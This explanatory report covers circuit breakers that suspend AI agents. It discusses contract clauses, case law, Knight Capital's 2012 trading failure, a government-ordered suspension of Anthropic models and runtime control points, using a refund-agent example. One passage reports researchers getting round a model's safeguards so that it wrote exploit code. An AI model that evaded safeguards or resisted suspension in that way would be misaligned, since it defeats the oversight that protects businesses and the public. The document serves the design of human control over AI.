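# Circuit breakers that suspend an AI system when it acts against a business's interests

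## What a circuit breaker for an AI system is

An AI circuit breaker is a mechanism that suspends an AI system when a stated condition occurs and keeps it suspended until a person or other software resets it. It can be a contract term that gives someone the right to interrupt the system, code that interrupts it, or both. In such a contract, the supplier is the firm that provides the AI system, and the customer is the business that uses it and whose interests are at stake. *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025), a law-firm article in the National Law Review, describes the idea as emerging in technology contracts, and the Society for Computers and Law has drafted such a clause.

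Circuit breakers matter most for AI agents, systems that take actions such as making payments, placing orders or deleting data, as well as producing text. Somebody can read a letter drafted by an AI system before it goes out, but if an agent pays the wrong person, the money has gone by the time anyone looks.

The discussion below uses an invented example. A retailer uses an AI agent, the refund agent, to issue refunds to shoppers and order stock from wholesalers. The agent takes 100,000 actions a day, including 2,000 refunds averaging £40, so it refunds about £80,000 a day. A day without the agent costs the retailer £20,000. The agent's authority is the set of actions the retailer allows it to take on the retailer's behalf. A prejudicial act is an act of the agent that harms the retailer's interests, though the contract has to define what counts as harm.

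Tripping, or activating, a circuit breaker suspends the AI system. Suspension is a temporary stop from which the system can restart, whereas termination ends its use permanently. The two possible errors are a false trip, which suspends a system that was behaving properly, and a missed trip, which leaves a harmful one running. For the retailer, a false trip that lasts a day costs as much as paying 500 average-sized refunds to people who weren't entitled to them.

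### The five parts

A circuit breaker needs a signal, a threshold, someone or something that decides, a means of stopping and a way of resetting.

The signal is a measured quantity of the system's behaviour, such as the total the refund agent has refunded in the past hour. The threshold is the value of the signal at which the system should stop. Together they form the trigger, the condition that activates the breaker.

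Something then has to compare the two and order the stop. This can be a few lines of code or a named employee with a dashboard and a telephone. Engineers easily overlook this step in an automatic breaker because nobody seems to be making a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that tripping a breaker is a decision to stop, so the body that governs the agent should own the condition that trips it, and a developer should not bury that condition in the code as a constant. The paper also requires a record of each halt, with the condition that caused it, the time and the state of the agent.

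The retailer could stop the agent by shutting down the software, or by withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system and leaving the rest running. Resetting the breaker depends on a restart condition, which is what someone must show or do before the agent may run again. The condition may include rolling the agent back to an earlier version.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, includes all five parts. It suggests breakers for enclosed markets in which many AI agents trade. Automated monitoring would trip them on signals such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or an abnormal share of resources held by one group. The response would range from limiting how often particular agents may act to pausing all non-essential activity. Each halt would trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume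 once the overseers had classified the problem and, where necessary, contained it. The proposal is only a design on paper, and it omits the hardest part of that design, the thresholds.

### Where the idea comes from

The original circuit breaker protects electrical wiring by opening a pair of contacts to stop the current when it exceeds what the wiring can safely carry. Unlike a fuse, which must be replaced after it blows, a breaker can be reset and used again. In the common household type, a metal strip bends as it heats and trips the breaker during a sustained moderate overload, while an electromagnet trips it at once on a large surge. A motor can therefore draw extra current for a moment as it starts without tripping the breaker. Much of the difficulty with AI systems is likewise in telling harmless surges from faults, since a busy hour of refunds can look like a fault for a while.

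Stock exchanges borrowed the name for a rule that halts trading when prices fall too far. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the first such rules in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) recounts their history, which is largely one of revised thresholds. The 1988 rules halted trading for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it lost 400. The lower trigger was 350 points by October 1997, when the breaker tripped for the first time. The market had fallen only 4.5 per cent, and after trading resumed, prices dropped to the second trigger. The SEC then switched to percentage thresholds and set the lowest at 10 per cent, so the breaker did not trip in the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market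 dropped 9 per cent and rebounded.

The present US thresholds, set in 2012, are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous day's close in the S&P 500, a broader share index. According to the SEC's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent halts trading across the market for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. The 7 and 13 per cent breakers can each trip only once a day. The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives 15 minutes as a minimum, after which each share reopens through an auction that a person may have to run.

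These breakers trip rarely. The 2012 thresholds were first reached on four days in March 2020. The exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed that trading had stopped and restarted as designed and saw no sign of harm, but it found the evidence on calming inconclusive, even with excellent data and after more than thirty years of market-wide breakers. Because the breakers trip so rarely, nobody can assume they work, and NYSE Regulation reminds certain member firms in *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) that they must join at least one industry-wide test each year.

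Programmers have their own version. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making it popular. The problem it solves arises when one program calls another over a network and the other stops answering. Each call waits until it times out, the waiting calls use up memory and connections, and the first program fails too. The remedy is to route the calls through a small piece of code that can refuse them. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after the electrical device, so that "closed" means the system is working:

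1. Closed. Requests pass through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If the count exceeds a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and starts a timer. The count returns to zero at regular intervals, so a few scattered failures do not add up to a trip.
2. Open. Every request fails at once, without reaching the troubled service. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open.
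3. Half-open. A limited number of requests go through as a trial. If enough of them succeed in a row, the breaker closes and the failure count starts again from zero. If one fails, the breaker opens again and the timer restarts.

The breaker in Fowler's sample code trips after five failures and waits a tenth of a second before allowing a trial call. His simplest version has no half-open state and stays open until something external resets it. He wants operations staff to be able to trip or reset any breaker by hand.

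Two features of this pattern work poorly for AI agents. The software breaker counts failed calls, but the system logs a refund paid to a fraudster as a success because the payment goes through. The timer is based on the expectation that the fault will clear, or that someone will repair it, while the breaker is open, but an agent that has started to misread the refund policy will still misread it when the timer runs out. Fowler's simplest version is therefore the better starting point for the refund agent. The half-open state can be added later, as a supervised trial on a handful of refunds once somebody has found the cause.

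Engineers have begun to adapt the signals that open a breaker to suit AI agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that maintain computer systems. Its breaker opens when an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, keeps requesting things that policy forbids, or makes a change that does not improve the problem it was meant to fix. A person then takes over. These signals detect an agent that is active but making no progress, which a count of failed network calls would miss.

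"Circuit breakers" is also the name of a different method, published by Zou and colleagues in 2024, that changes the AI model itself by training it to resist producing harmful output.

### How it differs from neighbouring controls

Several other controls stop an AI system or something it is doing. They differ in what triggers them and how much they stop.

| Control | What sets it off | What stops | What happens next |
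|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | One action that breaks a rule | That action | The system carries on |
| Approval step | One action of a listed kind | That action, until a person answers | The system carries on with other work |
| Circuit breaker | A signal reaching its threshold | The system, or a stated part of it | Nothing runs until the reset |
| Manual kill switch | A person's judgement | The system | Some switches allow no recovery |
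| Right to terminate | An event named in the contract | The contract | The parties wind up the arrangement |

The US rule for single shares combines a guardrail and a breaker. The guardrail prevents any trade outside a price band around the share's recent average. The breaker pauses trading in the share for five minutes if the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds. The refund agent also needs both, because a guardrail that can refuse a single refund of £900 won't stop a thousand undeserved refunds of £40, each within the limit. Repeated refusals are also a good warning sign, since an agent that runs into the same guardrail fifty times in an hour probably has something wrong with it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats allowing and denying an action as the two extremes among six ways of intervening,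 on the grounds that indiscriminate blocking makes an agent useless and indiscriminate permission makes it unsafe.

Approval steps require a person to review each risky action before the agent takes it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a reviewer who sees who asked for the action, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the effect. The approval covers that one action and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for another. This protection is strong, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a clerk needed one minute for each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily refunds, checking them would take more than 33 hours a day, and the retailer might as well do without the agent. Approval therefore suits rare and serious actions, while a breaker suits frequent, small ones whose danger lies in their total.

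The line between a breaker and a kill switch is less clear, partly because people use the words loosely. Vendors sell different kinds of product as "kill switches", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the term to a breaker that suspends a whole class of agents. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) gives a more useful scale, in which responses rise with severity from slowing individual actions, through pausing the agent and isolating it from sensitive resources, to an irreversible kill switch. In this report, a manual kill switch means a stop that has no signal or threshold of its own and works only if a person notices the trouble and acts. That can be too slow. *AGENTSAFE* gives the example of a medical agent whose operator promises to halt any unauthorised attempt to open patient records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9 per cent of the time, which is faster than a person could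 act.

A contractual right to terminate does not by itself stop software. Termination is also a drastic response to a fault that an engineer might fix in an afternoon. An ordinary contractual right to suspend a service comes closer to a circuit breaker, but the National Law Review article questions whether traditional suspension and termination rights define each party's rights and duties clearly enough when an AI system starts to misbehave.

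### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, shows what can happen when some of the parts of a circuit breaker are present but nothing connects them. The system that failed was conventional software, not AI, but the comparison holds because a breaker acts on what a system does, whatever the reason. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

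Knight used an automatic router that took in large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent order. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was filled, but Knight moved that counter in 2005 and didn't test Power Peg afterward.

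When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending child orders and could not detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with unintended positions, holding $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million on them.

From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees watched a very large position build up in an internal account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display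 it or raise an alarm when the position passed it. The screen's figures were also delayed under heavy volume.

Knight had a signal, the size of the position, and a threshold, the $2 million limit, but it had no decider. No software compared the position with the limit and cut off the orders, and no employee had instructions to do so. Knight had a means of stopping the router only in the sense that it eventually did stop it; the SEC found no procedure for halting the router in response to its own abnormal behaviour. One of Knight's own trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a breaker tied to the $2 million limit would have tripped almost immediately. With a limit that low, it might also have tripped on busy days when nothing was wrong.

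Instead of suspending the router, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while it went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which rolled a live system back to a faulty version. Those seven servers then began to run Power Peg as well. If the technicians had suspended the router first, the same wrong guess would have wasted some time but lost no money.

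Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). Among other criticisms, the SEC said Knight's technical staff had needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The refund agent handles far smaller sums. If its refunds are spread evenly over the day, it pays out about £2,500 in 45 minutes of normal work. But a system's normal pace doesn't limit how fast it can run when something breaks. Knight's system turned 212 orders into 4 million trades after the market opened, so the £2,500 figure is weak evidence that having a person check the refund agent once an hour is enough protection.

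## Contract clauses that allow an AI system to be suspended

Knight Capital owned the router that caused its losses, so its managers could switch it off without anyone's permission. The retailer's refund agent runs on the supplier's computers, so the retailer may have no way to stop it if it starts paying the wrong people. If the supplier stops the agent on its own initiative, it may break its promise to provide the service. A suspension clause sets out in advance who may stop the system, on what grounds and at whose expense.

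### Who may stop the system

The Society for Computers and Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) offers sample clauses for contracts under the law of England and Wales. It has a "pro-supplier" set for off-the-shelf products and a "pro-customer" set for systems that the supplier trains and adapts for one customer. The society acknowledges that the labels are artificial, since the buyer of an off-the-shelf product sometimes has the stronger bargaining position. The two sets differ in who can stop the system under the circuit-breaker clause, which is S1.8 in the pro-supplier set and C1.8 in the pro-customer set.

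Under S1.8, the supplier may use a breaker whenever, "acting reasonably", it considers this necessary. According to the drafting note, a supplier would want this right because the system might do something nobody intended, damage the supplier's reputation or break the law. The note does not mention harm to the customer's business, although this would often accompany the other harms. Suppliers will also resist any duty to give warning, according to the note, because there may be no time for it. S1.8 does not limit how long the system may stay off or require the supplier to restart it, so a customer could wait for months without knowing whether it still has a service.

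Clause C1.8 requires the supplier to build in a breaker that can stop the system immediately on the customer's instructions. The parties can add a schedule of other circumstances in which the breaker must be able to work. Optional wording also requires the supplier to keep a number of earlier versions, log the differences between them, and roll the system back when the customer asks. According to the drafting note, roll-back may be impossible once the system is part of the customer's own environment, unless the supplier still maintains it. Keeping old versions also costs money, and the parties have to agree who pays.

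C1.8 requires a breaker that can stop the system in the listed circumstances, but it does not oblige anyone to watch for those circumstances or to act when they occur. A retailer could sign the clause, fill in the schedule carefully and still, like Knight, have nobody in charge of ordering the stop.

The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency closes part of this gap in its AI contract template, published on BuyICT, the government's website for buying technology. Under the template, the seller must provide the same kind of breaker, and the buyer must have its own control for operating it, so the buyer can suspend the system even when it can't reach the seller.

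The template also requires the seller of an off-the-shelf product to stop the system immediately after becoming aware of an "AI Incident" or "AI Hazard" (clause 38.4). If the seller only suspects one, it must notify the buyer and follow the buyer's reasonable directions. For bespoke systems, and for standard products that the seller also installs and adjusts, the buyer can choose whether to include a duty to stop (clause 44.5). A buyer that includes it can extend it to malfunctions, unintended behaviour that affects a service, and breaches of the law.

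Two weaknesses would worry the retailer. First, one of the optional grounds for suspension covers a system that is producing "incorrect or harmful" outputs, with no minimum number. An agent that got 99.9 per cent of its 100,000 daily actions right would still make 100 mistakes a day, so on a literal reading the seller could never leave it running. Second, the seller's duty to suspend the system often depends on what the seller knows. In the off-the-shelf version, the buyer is responsible for refining the system and monitoring its refinements, and the seller does not have to monitor outputs that depend solely on the buyer's inputs and settings. If the retailer had written its own refund policy into the agent and the agent misapplied it, the seller might not know, and so might have no duty to suspend the agent.

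Clause 44.5 also requires the seller to contact the buyer at once to agree what to do if the seller reasonably considers that an immediate stop would cause irreversible harm beyond the harm of continuing. This exception makes sense for a government that might use AI to dispatch ambulances. It would rarely help the supplier of the refund agent, because shoppers can usually wait a day for their money. Clause 38.4 has no such exception, though an off-the-shelf product can also be used for work that is dangerous to interrupt.

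| Clause | Who may or must stop the system | Grounds | Payment during the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society for Computers and Law, S1.8 | The supplier may | The supplier reasonably considers it necessary | No compensation or refund |
| Society for Computers and Law, C1.8 | The customer may, through the supplier | None needed; the parties may list others | Not covered |
| BuyICT, 38.4 | The buyer may; the seller must | None needed for the buyer; awareness of an incident or hazard for the seller | Not covered |
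| BuyICT, 44.5 | The buyer may; the seller must, if the parties include this duty | As in 38.4, plus any listed faults; exception for irreversible harm | Not covered |

The customer's power to suspend an agent is of little use if the supplier can argue before complying. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a law-firm article from October 2025, describes "kill-switch" rights that let the customer suspend an agent immediately if it behaves unpredictably or creates a compliance risk, even if the vendor disagrees. C1.8 comes close to this by referring to the customer's instructions, but it does not cover cases where the supplier thinks an instruction is a mistake. The supplier might have good reasons to object. It may know that the unusual refunds come from a product recall, or it may run one shared system for fifty retailers and be unable to stop it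 for only one. The supplier should solve the shared system's design problem before it signs. If there is a recall, it should telephone the customer, who can then reset the breaker.

### What a breaker clause adds to ordinary rights

Most technology contracts already include some right to suspend the service, some right to terminate the contract, and service levels, which are measurable promises about performance. A supplier negotiating with the retailer may well say that these are enough.

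An ordinary suspension clause mainly lets a supplier cut off a customer that has failed to pay or has misused the service. It does little for a customer that wants to stop the agent. Termination for breach usually gives the party in breach time to fix the problem. Even a milder remedy can take days. Under the Australian template, a buyer may demand a "Cure Plan" if performance is unsatisfactory, and the seller then has five days to produce a document covering the causes, the proposed repair, temporary measures and the risks. The refund agent would issue 10,000 refunds worth £400,000 in that time. A Cure Plan is a sensible way to repair the agent if someone has already stopped it.

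Service levels also fail because they typically measure whether a system is running and how fast it responds. An agent that approves every fraudulent refund within half a second scores well on both. Morgan Lewis therefore describes a vendor's duty to detect outputs outside agreed limits, and to pause or retrain the model even when the system counts as "available" under the usual definitions.

A seller can also lose money under its service levels for using the breaker. The Australian template reduces the price when the seller misses a service level, and where the level is 100 per cent, a single lapse counts as a failure. A seller that promised 100 per cent availability would therefore miss the target by stopping a faulty agent for an hour. The price reduction does not apply, however, to the extent that the buyer "significantly contributed" to the failure. If the buyer uses the breaker itself,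 the seller can argue that the buyer caused the downtime, and the buyer can reply that the faulty agent caused it. The template does not settle that dispute. Parties who add a breaker to a standard contract should therefore state whether suspended time counts against availability. It probably should if the agent was at fault.

A National Law Review article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs lists six matters to negotiate. The parties must define the triggers and decide whether each one allows a party to interrupt the system, suspend it for longer or terminate the contract. They must settle who finds the cause of the failure and who pays for the repair, including any roll-back or retraining. They must also agree on what happens to payments, the conditions for restarting, and who is liable for the errors and for the suspension itself. C1.8 covers the stop and the roll-back, and leaves most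 of the rest to other parts of the contract or to later argument.

The list is useful mainly because its points depend on each other. If the contract stops fees during a suspension but does not specify who investigates, the supplier has a strong reason to find quickly that nothing was wrong, and the retailer has no right to a second opinion. Morgan Lewis describes one way to reduce such conflicts, a "retraining window", a fixed period in which the supplier must update or retrain a model after somebody finds a serious fault. The supplier can also run the agent in "shadow mode", where it works in parallel without affecting live decisions. The refund agent would keep proposing refunds for comparison while clerks decided the real ones.

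### How a court would review the decision to stop

A supplier has to decide quickly and on poor information whether to stop the agent, so it will sometimes be wrong. A mistaken suspension may breach the contract, depending on how much judgement the clause leaves to the supplier.

English courts have a settled approach to contracts that let one party make a decision affecting both. The leading case is *Braganza v BP Shipping* (UK Supreme Court, 2015). Mr Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared from the ship in the mid-Atlantic. Under his contract, his widow would receive no death benefit if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP investigated and concluded that he had probably killed himself. By three votes to two, the court held that BP could not rely on that opinion, because the company had not properly considered that suicide is generally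 unlikely and that the evidence for it therefore needed to be strong.

The majority borrowed a test from the law on decisions by public bodies. The decision-maker must consider what is relevant, ignore what is not, and reach a result that a reasonable decision-maker could have reached. The judges do not ask what they would have decided. They also said that an employer's decisions call for closer scrutiny than those of a party to an ordinary commercial contract, so a software supplier can expect somewhat less scrutiny than BP received.

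Suppose a supplier suspends a retailer's agent when refunds triple on 27 December, and the cause turns out to be unwanted Christmas presents. If the supplier did not consider the date, the retailer has a good argument that the supplier ignored an obviously relevant fact. If the supplier noticed the date, found that refunds were far higher than last December's and could not reach anyone at the retailer, a court would probably accept the decision even though it was a false trip. That would change if the supplier's e-mails showed that it had suspended the agent to press the retailer about an unpaid invoice, which has nothing to do with the agent's safety.

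S1.8 goes further than the test in *Braganza*, because the words "acting reasonably" are an express promise. The implied test mainly applies to decisions that are irrational or badly made, whereas under an express promise a court can compare the supplier with a reasonable supplier in the same position. The two standards will often lead to the same result, but a customer that has to accept a supplier's right to suspend should still insist on the word "reasonably", since it is easy to ask for and leaves less to dispute.

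Under C1.8, by contrast, the customer can stop the system without first having to form an opinion about anything. In *Mid Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust v Compass Group* (2013), a hospital trust had a contractual right to deduct from its caterer's payments for poor service. The Court of Appeal refused to imply a term that the trust must not use this right arbitrarily, because the trust was only choosing whether to exercise a right it already had. On that reasoning, the retailer could probably stop the agent for a bad reason or for none. Suppliers can ask for a clause that requires grounds for stopping, but then every urgent stop could lead to a lawsuit, and the retailer's night manager will want to call a lawyer first. It is better to leave the right unlimited and deal with abuse through the fees.

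Automatic triggers reduce this difficulty. If the contract sets the breaker to trip when refunds exceed a stated sum in an hour, the court only has to determine whether they did. That makes the records important. The Society for Computers and Law notes that a party usually needs records to prove a breach, and suggests that the parties consider presuming a supplier liable if it fails to keep them. The Australian template requires automatic logs and gives the buyer access to them throughout the contract.

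A trial may also be a year or more away, and the retailer loses £20,000 for each day without the agent. The retailer can ask for an urgent order, but a judge will hesitate to make a supplier restart a system that the supplier calls dangerous. In practice, for the first few weeks, the party that can suspend the agent controls whether it runs, and the court decides afterwards who pays.

### Fees and losses

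S1.8 denies the customer any compensation or refund, but only when the supplier has used the breaker in accordance with the clause, which requires it to act reasonably. If the supplier acted unreasonably, the customer can claim damages in the ordinary way, subject to any other limits in the contract.

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also limits suspension clauses, though the society's sample clauses leave it aside along with other legislation. A supplier that deals on its own written standard terms cannot rely on a term entitling it to provide no service at all, unless the term is reasonable. A right to stop a dangerous system would probably be reasonable, but a right to keep charging the full fee when the supplier has switched the system off because of the supplier's own mistake looks harder to defend.

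Suppose the retailer pays a fixed fee of £30,000 a month, or about £1,000 a day. During a ten-day suspension, it would pay about £10,000 in fees and lose £200,000 from the agent's absence. Negotiators tend to argue about the fees because they are easy to see, but a refund would cover only a twentieth of the retailer's losses. Unless the contract also deals with those losses, under the ordinary rules a supplier that suspends wrongfully owes the losses it could have foreseen when it signed the contract, up to any cap in the contract.

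Payment terms also affect whether anybody trips the breaker. A supplier that earns a fee for every action loses income as soon as it stops the agent, so it will be tempted to wait. If fees stop automatically, the retailer could in theory trip the breaker to avoid paying in a quiet month. A loss of £20,000 a day makes that unlikely here, but it is a real risk when the system is less valuable to its user.

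Giving the customer a button to suspend an AI system can weaken the customer's claim for damages. Under English law, a party cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. If the refund agent overpays shoppers all weekend and the retailer sues, the supplier will ask why the retailer did not press the button on Saturday morning. A better dashboard makes this argument stronger. A retailer that accepts the right to stop the agent should either arrange for somebody to watch it or negotiate a clause stating that the right creates no duty to monitor.

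S1.8 creates the reverse problem, because it gives the supplier a right but no duty. If the supplier sees the overpayments and does nothing, it has not breached S1.8. The retailer would have to rely on another promise in the contract, such as one about service quality. But S1.5, in the same pro-supplier set, excludes any term that the system is fit for its purpose or of satisfactory quality.

### Suspension under a supplier's standard terms

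Few retailers negotiate with the companies that develop large AI models. The firm that supplies the refund agent probably builds it on one of these models and accepts the developer's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, are a good example of such terms.

Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack, that the customer or the customer's users are breaking the law or Anthropic's rules, or that serving the customer is illegal or would materially increase Anthropic's costs. It may also suspend access when one of its own vendors cuts off something it needs. Harm to the customer's business is not one of these grounds. The customer also cannot order Anthropic to stop a model, but it hardly needs to, since it can stop sending requests.

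Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension and to resume access as soon as reasonably possible after the cause is resolved, "where curable". It accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. Both sides also exclude liability for lost profits and cap most other claims at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Customers pay for what they use, so a suspended customer incurs no new charges, but separate terms govern credit bought in advance.

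A customer disputing a suspension must first spend up to 45 days trying to resolve it informally. The dispute then goes to arbitration. For British customers, the arbitrator is in Dublin and applies Irish law, under which *Braganza* may be persuasive but is not binding. The terms allow the customer to ask a court for an urgent order. Without one, the refund agent could be off for the whole 45 days before arbitration began, at a cost of £900,000.

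Anthropic's terms are not unusual in giving the supplier this power. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a record from a site that monitors terms of service, counts similar provisions on 263 of 352 platforms. The count is at best a rough guide, because the category is loose enough to include a term about the dating app Tinder withdrawing special offers. The record is more useful as evidence that the same grounds for suspension and the same exclusion of liability were in place on 11 May 2026, a month before Anthropic had to suspend one of its main products.

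### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). Three days later, the US government cited national security and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

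The government was concerned about a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one instance it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new safety classifier, a program that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

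Fable 5 was off for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June. No customer had asked for the suspension, and neither Anthropic nor its customers could have ended it on their own. If the refund agent had depended on Fable 5 and had no substitute, the retailer would have lost £360,000.

Anthropic's terms fit these events well for most customers, because the law prohibited Anthropic from serving foreign nationals and illegality is one of the listed grounds. An American company whose staff were all US citizens is a harder case, because the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. Anthropic would have to rely on its right to act on a reasonable belief. That belief was easy to defend on the evening of 12 June, when the order was already in force and Anthropic had no means of checking nationality. By the end of June, the American company could have asked why nobody had offered it a way to prove who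 its users were. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, so selective access was possible by then, at least with official consent.

This question matters because the exclusion of liability covers only a suspension on one of the listed grounds. An American customer that proved the ground did not apply to it would escape that exclusion, but would still face the general bar on claims for lost profits and the cap based on its fees. It would therefore recover little after a long dispute.

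The effect on users depended on how they reached the model. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, according to am.ee's Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests to Fable 5 from developers' software failed. A refund agent with no fallback model would have stopped mid-task.

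Switching to a fallback model can create another contractual problem. If the supplier moved the refund agent to Opus 4.8 overnight, the retailer would have a working agent that it had never tested with that model. The Australian template allows the seller to use only a model that the contract names or the buyer approves in writing. This protects the buyer from a change of model without its knowledge, but could leave it without an agent until the replacement is approved. The parties can solve this by testing and approving a second model in advance.

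Customers also got back a slightly different product, in which requests that the new classifier blocks now go to Opus 4.8. The price changed for some subscribers as well. am.ee reports that Fable 5 was to be free on several paid plans until 22 June, so the suspension cut the last ten days of that offer. MacRumors reports that when the model returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and had to buy usage credits after that.

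The retailer has no contract with Anthropic, so its only claim would be against the firm that supplied the refund agent. S1.8 would not clearly help either company, because it deals with a supplier that chooses to stop its own system. The retailer's contract should specify what happens when a company further up the supply chain, or a government, decides to stop the system.

### An illustrative clause for the refund agent

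The clause below is an illustration written for this report, not a published precedent or legal advice. It gives the retailer an unlimited right to stop the agent and the supplier a narrow one. Suppliers will probably object most to paragraph 6, which fixes a daily sum for wrongful suspension. The retailer would ask for £20,000, its actual daily loss, and English courts generally enforce an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A supplier that earns £1,000 a day from the contract will want a much lower figure or a short maximum period. The half fee in paragraph 5, £500 a day, compensates the supplier for an unnecessary stop but is too small to make the retailer hesitate in an emergency.

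1. **Breaker.** The Supplier shall build into the Agent a circuit breaker that immediately prevents the Agent from issuing refunds and placing orders. The Supplier shall test the breaker every [three] months and send the Customer the results.
2. **Automatic suspension.** The Supplier shall monitor the Agent for the conditions in Schedule 1 and shall ensure that the breaker trips, without waiting for any person, when one of them occurs.
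3. **Suspension by the Customer.** The Customer may trip the breaker at any time and for any reason, either through a control that the Supplier provides or by instructing the Supplier. The Supplier shall carry out an instruction within [five] minutes, whether or not it agrees. This right does not oblige the Customer to monitor the Agent.
4. **Suspension by the Supplier.** The Supplier may trip the breaker if it reasonably believes that the Agent is causing or is about to cause serious harm, or that the law forbids the Supplier to run the Agent for the Customer. The Supplier shall suspend no more of the Agent than necessary, tell the Customer at once and give written reasons within [24] hours.
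5. **Fees.** The Customer pays no fees for a period of suspension. If the Customer tripped the breaker under paragraph 3 and the Supplier shows that the Agent was working properly, the Customer shall pay half of the fixed fee for that period.
6. **Wrongful suspension.** If the Supplier trips the breaker without grounds under paragraph 2, 3 or 4, it shall pay the Customer £[amount] for each day of suspension, up to [number] days. The Customer has no other claim for the loss of the Agent during those days.
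7. **Loss of an underlying model.** If another company or a public authority withdraws a model on which the Agent depends, the Supplier shall switch the Agent to the reserve model named in Schedule 2, which the Customer has tested and approved. If the reserve model is also unavailable, the Supplier shall suspend the Agent, and no fees are payable until it runs again.
8. **Records.** The Supplier shall keep the Agent's logs from [seven] days before each suspension until [two] years after it, and shall give the Customer a copy on request.
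9. **Restart.** The Supplier shall not restart the Agent after a suspension until the parties have met the conditions in Schedule 3.

**Schedule 1: Conditions that trip the breaker.** [The parties to complete.]

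## How a running system is suspended and restarted

The clause for the refund agent requires a breaker that "immediately" stops refunds and orders, but stopping takes time. Software has to detect the fault, a person or program has to issue a stop command, and the command has to reach whatever is sending the money. If a fault makes the agent pay three £40 refunds every second, about 130 times its usual rate, each second of delay costs the retailer £120.

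### Where software can observe the agent

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* identifies seven points at which control software, separate from the agent, can observe the agent's work and intervene. When a shopper complains to the refund agent about a broken lamp, the points are:

1. Planning. The agent decides to refund the shopper.
2. Retrieval. It looks up the order and the refund policy.
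3. Choice of tool. It selects the refund function of the payment system.
4. Details. It fills in the shopper's card and the amount, £40.
5. Commitment. The request goes to the payment system.
6. Result. The payment system replies.
7. Record. The control software completes the log entry and seals it against changes.

Until commitment, the control software can prevent the refund by holding back the request. After that, the retailer has to recover the money. Most existing controls act at commitment because that is where the agent calls other software. A breaker that adds up refunds works well there, but planning is a better place to catch a very large mistake. If the agent decides to refund all 9,000 people who bought the lamp, the plan shows this before any money moves, while a running total shows it only after hundreds of refunds. However, most current agent software gives less access to planning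 than to any other stage.

The breaker should count refunds when the requests go out. If it waits for replies and the payment system takes 20 seconds to answer, the total will always be 60 refunds, or £2,400, behind the faulty agent.

### Why the breaker belongs outside the model

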